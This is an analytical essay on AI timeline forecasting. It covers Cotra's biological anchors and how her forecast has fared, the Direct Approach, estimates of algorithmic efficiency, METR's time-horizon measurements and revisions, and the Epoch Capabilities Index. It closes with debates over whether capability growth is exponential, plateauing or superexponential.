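*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) moved Cotra's median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. It raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent and put the probability by 2050 at 60 percent. The main reason was that she now thought less capable AI could be transformative. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because that would speed up everything else. AI research also seemed possible to learn from short training examples, so she no longer thought the first transformative systems had to be good at picking up unfamiliar skills. She also gave separate weight to the possibility that a larger successor to GPT-3 would be enough.

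So most of the ten-year shift came from a different threshold and not from new data on computing trends.

One of Cotra's updates went the other way, toward a later date. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that training smaller networks on more data produces better models from the same computation. Cotra's method fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so she concluded that this network would need more data and that transformative AI was therefore further off. A commenter objected that a more efficient way to train models can't reasonably delay AI. The objection seems right unless there is a strong reason to believe that the network must be the size of a brain.

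Commenters also noticed that Cotra's probability fell from almost 4 percent a year in the late 2030s to 1 percent a year in the 2040s. She replied that spending on training was growing fast from a low base and could not keep growing that fast for decades. Any forecast of this kind concentrates the probability in the years when computation grows fastest, because that is when the largest run passes the most candidate requirements.

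### How the forecast has fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report, relying on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a successor model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's data and projections, Crox put the figure at 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical computation with threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

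The forecasters were close on spending and the price of computation, though they ignored that companies were training models for longer. They were wrong about algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year. This error accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70 percent a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal as directly as on a standard test. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed the requirement would halve only every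 three and a half years. She also capped the total reduction by 2100 at about a hundredfold, which would take a little over four years if methods improved threefold a year.

Alexander puts the gap that AI had to close at about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. With steady growth from 2020, it would close by about 2042 at the expected rate and by about 2032 at Crox's rate. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she expected growth to slow down. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander is impressed that correcting the growth rates brings the old model into line with current opinion. But many people who now expect AGI around 2030 have seen the same growth data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model works. So far, only the growth rates have been checked against events, not the estimate of how much compute is required.

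Sarma and colleagues report that compute-based models as a group now give central estimates in the 2030s. They also recommend that people outside the forecasting organizations test the models' main assumptions, as happens with climate models.

### Are the anchors relevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation obsolete. He argued that if deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, someone would probably find something better before then.

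Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out and defended the anchors as a way to set limits on the date. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but the limits are far apart. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by seventeen orders of magnitude, which would take about 31 years to cover at the growth rate expected in 2020, or 14 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

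Alexander concludes that no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind had appeared by early 2026, and that progress had remained smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. I am more cautious about the second point. Opinion has moved towards Yudkowsky, but transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whose date was closer.

Another objection is that the date depends mostly on the compute requirement, which is largely guesswork. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, so the date hardly changes if only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days is kept. This is expected, since 35 percent of the weight lies below that anchor and 35 percent above it. But it shows only that the middle of the distribution is insensitive to its ends. If the right horizon is a few seconds instead of a few hours, the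 requirement falls by about three orders of magnitude, which brings the date forward by more than five years at 3.6-fold annual growth. Cotra moved her own median by ten years, mostly because she rethought the requirement.

Alexander also thinks that recent AI has ruled out the shortest horizon, because models can now do tasks that take people hours. This confuses two quantities. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to get useful feedback in training, whereas the time horizon is the length of the tasks the finished model can do. Developers trained the models that now handle hour-long tasks largely by having them predict the next word, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense. If anything, their success is evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than she expected.

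The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model, despite its complexity, was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Alexander thinks this objection was wrong about Moore's law but broadly right, because the result did depend on one or two poorly supported numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra had used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress when she should have used ranges, which made the final distribution too narrow. According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 review, her model gave only a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031.

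### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed the Direct Approach, which estimates the requirement without reference to the brain. It starts from how well language models predict text. A model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its loss measures how low a probability it gave, on average, to the tokens people actually wrote. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because people are not fully predictable. Scaling laws describe how loss approaches this minimum as training computation grows.

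The excess loss above the floor determines how easily an ideal judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. If the excess is d per token, measured in natural logarithms, the judge gains that much evidence with each token, on average, and reaches odds of R to 1 after about

tokens needed = ln(R) ÷ d.

For example, with an excess of 0.01, the judge reaches odds of ten to one after about 230 tokens, or a long paragraph. With an excess of 0.0001, the judge needs about 23,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. If even an ideal judge could not distinguish a model's papers from a scientist's, the model could presumably do whatever thinking goes into writing them. So the forecaster chooses a length of text that represents the milestone, works out how small the excess must be, and uses the scaling law to find the computation required. Barnett and Besiroglu treated the result as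 an upper bound, since AI could be transformative without imitating human writing perfectly.

This replaces a guess about brains with a measured relationship, but the forecaster still has to choose a length of text, and the estimated computation is extremely sensitive to that choice. Under the Chinchilla law, excess loss falls with roughly the 0.15th power of computation. Text ten times as long therefore requires a few million times the computation, whereas a horizon ten times as long requires only ten times as much in Cotra's formula. The floor is also uncertain because researchers can only estimate it by extrapolation, and a small error in it matters a great deal once the excess loss is tiny.

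The method also suits newer models less well. Since 2024, developers have increasingly trained their leading models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. This can improve a model's mathematics without improving its ability to imitate human text, so a scaling law for text prediction covers only part of what makes current models capable.

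### Why do estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ so much?

Researchers can count chips and dollars, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency by asking how much computation different models needed to reach the same capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with scores that combine results from 38 benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as

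C = k × ln(F) + b,

where k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from computation alone would take e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, or about six times as much each year.

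The weak point is k, which is estimated from four models per family. The Llama 2 family gives an efficiency gain of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Because k is in the exponent, halving it would turn a sixfold gain into a 34-fold one. Across the families, the plausible range is 1× (no gain) to 50×. A gain of 16× a year would fall within that range, and 60× would be slightly above it.

Estimates also differ because they measure different things.

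| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | About 1.7× | Computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy |
| Epoch AI | About 3× | Cost of developing a model, given better training techniques and data |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6× (1× to 50×) | Computation needed for a given capability, judged from the most capable models |
| Ho and colleagues | About 9× (3× to 40×) | The same, judged from the models that use their computation best |

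The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Alexander attributes the low AlexNet figure to the difficulty of the task, saying that researchers had already made the easy improvements in simple image recognition, while the best language models still had a lot of room to improve.

Estimates also differ in which models they include. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. A distilled model looks very efficient because its total excludes the computation spent on the larger model. Including distilled models would tend to raise the estimate. That may be reasonable for estimating how quickly others can cheaply catch up with today's best AI, but less so for forecasting when a new capability will arrive, because there is no better model to distill from.

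The price of using a trained model falls even faster. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. These prices are for running a model, so they don't belong in a formula for training.

Ho and colleagues also point out that they assume better methods save the same proportion of computation at every scale. Some methods may instead help large runs much more than small ones, in which case there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. The researchers did not have enough data to test this in detail.

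### How much computation do developers use now?

Measurements of physical computation are better. Epoch AI estimates that the training computation of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, it doubles in a little over five months. Crox's lower figure of 3.6-fold also includes projections for the next few years, which may explain some of the difference.

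Companies publish little about their newest models, so data on recent training runs are sparse. In July 2026, Epoch's largest known training run was still Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may well have reached that, but the figure is an extrapolation. Sustaining the trend would also require enough spending, chips and power.

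Where Grok 4 falls relative to Cotra's anchors depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Five years of progress at 3× a year would make its training equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is well above her figure for a human lifetime and about a hundredth of her figure for a brain-sized network with a short horizon. At 6× a year, the equivalent would be 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the short-horizon figure, and at 9× it would be three times that figure. So a forecaster who adopts a higher rate of algorithmic progress has to apply it to the past as well, and then explain why AI that has already passed an anchor isn't transformative.

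Forecasters have since found another way to estimate the compute requirement. In the AI Futures Project's model, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), measurements of the time horizon on coding tasks help determine the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. This makes the forecast date less sensitive to errors in estimating algorithmic progress. If methods have improved faster than the forecaster thought, each past gain in capability took more effective compute, so the milestone needs more too. But effective compute will also grow faster, and the two corrections cancel if the trends stay steady. A requirement estimated from the brain has no such offset, so the error changes the forecast date.

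## How are dates derived from measured capabilities?

A forecast based on computing power depends on a guess about how much of it the milestone requires. A forecaster can avoid that guess by extrapolating what AI systems can do, but only with a measure that still works after years of progress. Most benchmarks don't last that long, and *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that nobody can compare scores on an old test with scores on the harder one that replaces it. Progress on one test also doesn't predict progress on another. In 2013, someone could perhaps have extrapolated speech-recognition scores to 2015, but couldn't have used them to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

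Two research groups have found ways around this. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, rates tasks by how long they take people, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which METR usually states for a 50 percent chance of success. For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks that take humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Sixty-six are single steps from a software developer's day and take at most 30 seconds. Another 157 are longer, self-contained technical tasks, and the other five are AI research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

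METR first times people with the relevant expertise. If several succeed at a task, METR defines its length as the geometric mean of their times, so a task that took one person 30 minutes and another two hours counts as one hour. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length. In a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions, METR calculated that 80 percent of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

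Each model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

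METR groups tasks that are close variants of each other into about 80 families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 has about four and a half times the influence of a single unrelated task, instead of 20 times. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples its families, tasks and attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval often extends a factor of two in both directions.

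Setting the chance of success to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope β is 1, and a tenth when β is 0.6. Measured slopes are in this range. tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that, on METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.8.

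The gap between the task lengths for 50 and 80 percent success is so wide because the chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Doubling the length of a task from 2 hours 17 minutes lowers GPT-5's estimated chance of success only from 50 to 36 percent. A task has to be much shorter for the chance to reach 80 percent, and only about nine minutes long for it to reach 90 percent.

### The series so far

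*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as of April 2026, in round figures. METR added the last row of this table in May.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
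| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in just under three years. That is seven and a half doublings, or one about every 140 days. From o1 onward, it doubled about every 100 days.

The last two rows are much less certain than the others. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it kept the results up to date, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The entry for Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower bound.

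A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, including all five AI research problems. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it did so well on the research problems. It passed every attempt at one that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Whatever the explanation, these five problems would affect the estimate much less if METR had more long tasks.

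### Two revisions

METR revised its estimates twice in early 2026. In January it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and uses different testing software. METR (2026) reports that estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, even though the models themselves had not changed.

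METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. A trend that starts in 2019 therefore still relies on old estimates for its earliest models.

The new doubling time was within the confidence interval of the old one. METR cautions that this is weaker support than it sounds, because the interval reflects how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets METR used overlap substantially.

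The second revision, on 3 March 2026, removed a penalty on large values of β that METR had mistakenly included in its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve a little too flat. A strong model can do most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. The penalty had therefore exaggerated the 50% horizons of strong models, and it had lowered the 80% horizons of nearly all models. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on those of earlier models.

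A model can improve and still get a shorter 50% time horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve fitted to a strong model predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless ones flatten the curve. Removing them made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, as one would expect from a more reliable model.

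### How fast is the horizon growing?

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes.

| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Since 2019, Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7× |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17× |

It is disputed whether the shorter doubling times reflect a lasting acceleration or a few high scores. They seem fairly robust to errors in the human completion times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data accounting for those errors, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons were less stable.

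METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

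These figures fit the earlier series reasonably well. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, and OpenAI released Astra seven months after Opus 4.6 came out, so the time horizon doubled about every four months. This is only a rough check, because "about a working week" is a rounded figure from a different set of tasks.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the 50% horizon will reach a working month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167 ÷ 12), or 3.8, more doublings.

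| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |
| 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |

These dates mix corrected and uncorrected figures. The 12-hour figure includes the March correction, but all three doubling times come from the January estimates, which still contained the mistake. The inconsistency is small. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024, so the correction might lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 93 days.

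The starting value matters much more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon reaches a working month at the end of November 2027 if the true value was 5 hours, or in July 2026 if it was 66. Starting from a working week in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, gives April 2027. That is probably the better estimate, since the longer tasks were meant for models of this strength, but it depends on second-hand figures.

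Requiring more reliability delays the date further. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 131 days, it reaches a working month in the second half of 2028, more than a year after the 50% horizon does. A company would want a success rate well above 80% before it stopped checking an AI's work. The curve is least trustworthy at those rates because it underestimates how often models fail at easy tasks.

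Changing the task length has a smaller effect. Going from a working month to a working year takes about 3.6 more doublings, which adds ten and a half months at 89 days per doubling and almost two years at 196 days. This calculation treats every doubling as equally hard, which may be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

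None of these is a date for AGI, which would need its own threshold. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that, if their results generalized to real software work, AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. How far the results generalize is disputed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 35 percent of internal research tasks lasting four to eight hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

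### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

Time horizons require people to attempt the tasks, which is slow and expensive. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores that already exist. Its method comes from the work by Ho and colleagues on algorithmic efficiency. They assume that each model has one capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

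score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

In the formula, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Scores saturate near 100 percent for models far above that level and near zero for models far below it, so a benchmark is informative only about models whose capability is near its difficulty.

Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The next table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on three benchmarks. The researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The other two benchmarks are invented.

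| Benchmark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (difficulty 0, slope 1) | 83% | 93% |
| Medium (difficulty 2, slope 3) | 23% | 88% |
| Hard (difficulty 4, slope 3) | Under 0.1% | 2% |

The same difference in capability produces a score gap of 10 percentage points on the easy test, 65 on the medium one and almost none on the hard one. Someone who looked only at WinoGrande, the easy test, might conclude that progress was slowing, while someone who looked only at the hard test might think it had barely started.

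The researchers fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared through other models that overlap with both. The fit doesn't use release dates or computation, so the method doesn't assume the roughly straight line that the best models follow over time.

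The leading models improved by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ECI applies the same method to newer data on a different scale, where GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. Judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the two scales, 14 points equal about 0.6 of the paper's units, close to the earlier rate. Progress at a single company may differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the index.

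One number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale, because a test's difficulty is hard to estimate when nearly every model scores close to zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

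### From index points to time horizons

A capability of 4.4 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues converted the scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured, and checked it on the rest. The result is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58).

This gives a time horizon of just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5, in line with METR's later estimates. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks usually accounted for less, with a median of 62 percent among the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reached 97 percent, but with only about ten models, and a close fit to so few points can easily happen by chance.

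An increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. A footnote in the paper gives this figure, but the main text gives around five months. The low end of the confidence interval for the growth rate corresponds to five months, and the high end to 3.4 months.

The conversion can also be run backwards, so that a horizon of 167 hours gives a capability of about 3.74. If the leading models start from GPT-5's level in August 2025 and gain 0.55 units a year, they reach 3.74 around the end of July 2027, or between March 2027 and January 2028 across the interval for the growth rate. METR's 131-day doubling time gives a similar date, June 2027, but the two estimates are only partly independent because the conversion formula comes from METR's own horizons.

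Ho and colleagues extended the trend by three years and got a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of 168 hours or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published figure is closer to the first, so it seems to count every hour of the day and night. If so, 17 weeks equals about 71 working weeks, and the interval runs from 11 to 126 working weeks. Reading the 17 weeks as working weeks would then understate the projection by a factor of about four, or two doublings.

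The researchers call the forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend and whether that could slow down. It also takes a conversion formula they fitted to models with horizons of a few hours at most and applies it to tasks hundreds of times longer.

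## Is the curve exponential, levelling off or steepening?

The dates in the previous section assume that each doubling takes as long as the last. The assumption matters little over two or three doublings, but a milestone such as the Automated Coder may be ten or more doublings away. The table shows how long 7, 14 and 21 doublings of the time horizon take if the first one takes four months.

| Later doublings | 7 doublings | 14 doublings | 21 doublings |
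|---|---|---|---|
| Each takes 10% longer than the last | 38 months | 112 months | 256 months |
| Each takes four months | 28 months | 56 months | 84 months |
| Each takes 10% less time than the last | 21 months | 31 months | 36 months |

The total time in the bottom row can never exceed 40 months, because the series 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. The curve reaches infinity at 40 months and crosses every threshold before then, whereas a sigmoid never crosses a threshold above its ceiling.

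Curves that end up so far apart can look alike at first. After a year, a horizon that doubles every four months has grown 8-fold, and one that starts at that pace but takes 10 percent less time for each successive doubling has grown about 10-fold. That difference is well within METR's margin of error, so a year of data isn't enough to tell them apart.

### Is progress levelling off?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future. The sigmoid from Ge, Bastani and Bastani appears to be the Wharton one that Scott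 Alexander lists among failed predictions of a levelling off.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each group measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of ten counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error in the horizon itself. A curve that gives GPT-2 a horizon of a minute, when the actual figure is a second or two, is wrong by a factor of 30 or more, but the error is less than a minute and hardly affects the fit. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but METR didn't fit its curve to minimize that quantity, and the curve has one parameter fewer. Ge and colleagues themselves say it isn't fair to compare curves fitted in such different ways.

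Their sigmoid implies a fairly low ceiling. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which here is in June 2025. The best time horizon on METR's original tasks was then between 59 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February) and 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5, released in August). If the curve passes close to these points, its ceiling is between about two and four and a half hours.

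Newer models soon exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. By January 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, though with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours on the revised tasks. Switching to those tasks raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at seven hours at most. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts at five hours, so that result alone doesn't rule out the ceiling. But Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a working week, so the sigmoid was almost certainly wrong.

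Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a time horizon is the product of two things:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning step by step, and "reasoning" is how much it gains from training to reason this way, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base capability grew exponentially until larger training runs became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the total rising.

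They also proved that if several such technologies multiply together and their inflection points are evenly spaced, the product grows roughly exponentially at first, more slowly as each technology passes its inflection point, and hardly at all after the last one. The product looks smooth even though each technology levels off. Extending the exponential therefore implicitly assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving at regular intervals. They have in the past decade, and Lindy's law gives some reason to expect more, but there is no guarantee that they will continue.

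This second model stays close to METR's original trend until July 2026 and then levels off. That trend, with a doubling time of 207 days, would have taken GPT-5's horizon to about seven hours by then. Reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, and base capability should have little growth left, so the ceiling is perhaps 15 hours, or a little over 20 on the revised tasks, which is about half a working week. Astra's figure is second-hand and comes from a newer set of tasks, but it suggests this curve was too low as well.

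None of this refutes the paper's main claim. Ge and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. A curve that fits 15 points closely and then fails within months illustrates the fragility they meant, but it gives no reason to expect a plateau soon.

### Why might the curve steepen?

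The main argument for steepening is that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. If an AI can do every task that people can do, however long, there is no task length at which its success rate falls to one half. So if AGI arrives at all, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point. Thomas Kwa of METR, who co-wrote the time horizon paper, considers this a good argument that growth will eventually be superexponential. The argument doesn't establish when the steepening would begin, and an exponential trend could last until shortly before AGI.

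Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that later doublings should be easier because of the skills they require. Doubling a horizon from one minute to two mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while doubling it from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly takes planning, dividing up work, and noticing mistakes. An AI that is good at these for one very long project should be good at them for another. From his own experience of coding, Lifland expects the effect to become substantial at horizons of weeks to months.

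Both arguments support the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave 40 to 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the remaining weight to a constant doubling time.

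The forecasters described this curve only in words. A computational physicist worked out the equation in June 2025: titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. If the horizon starts at H₀, the first doubling takes T₀, and each doubling is shorter by a fraction α, then after time t

horizon = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α)).

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/α. With the model's values, that is 45 months, or early 2029.

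This makes the threshold almost irrelevant. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would do. These differ by a factor of about 80. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon reaches them after 73 and 45 months, a gap of more than two years. On the steepening curve, it takes 37 and 29 months, a gap of less than eight months. (The actual model gives earlier dates, because it also assumes that AI speeds up AI research.)

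### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal objected to nearly every part of the model. Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and answered in detail in late 2025.

titotal thought the case for this particular curve was weak. One of the original reasons was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. titotal pointed out that this implies slower progress. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waits one month, the real time between them was six months longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another reason was that METR's horizons had recently grown faster. titotal replied that this could be a temporary burst or a move to a faster exponential, and the forecasters now agree that it is weak evidence for steepening.

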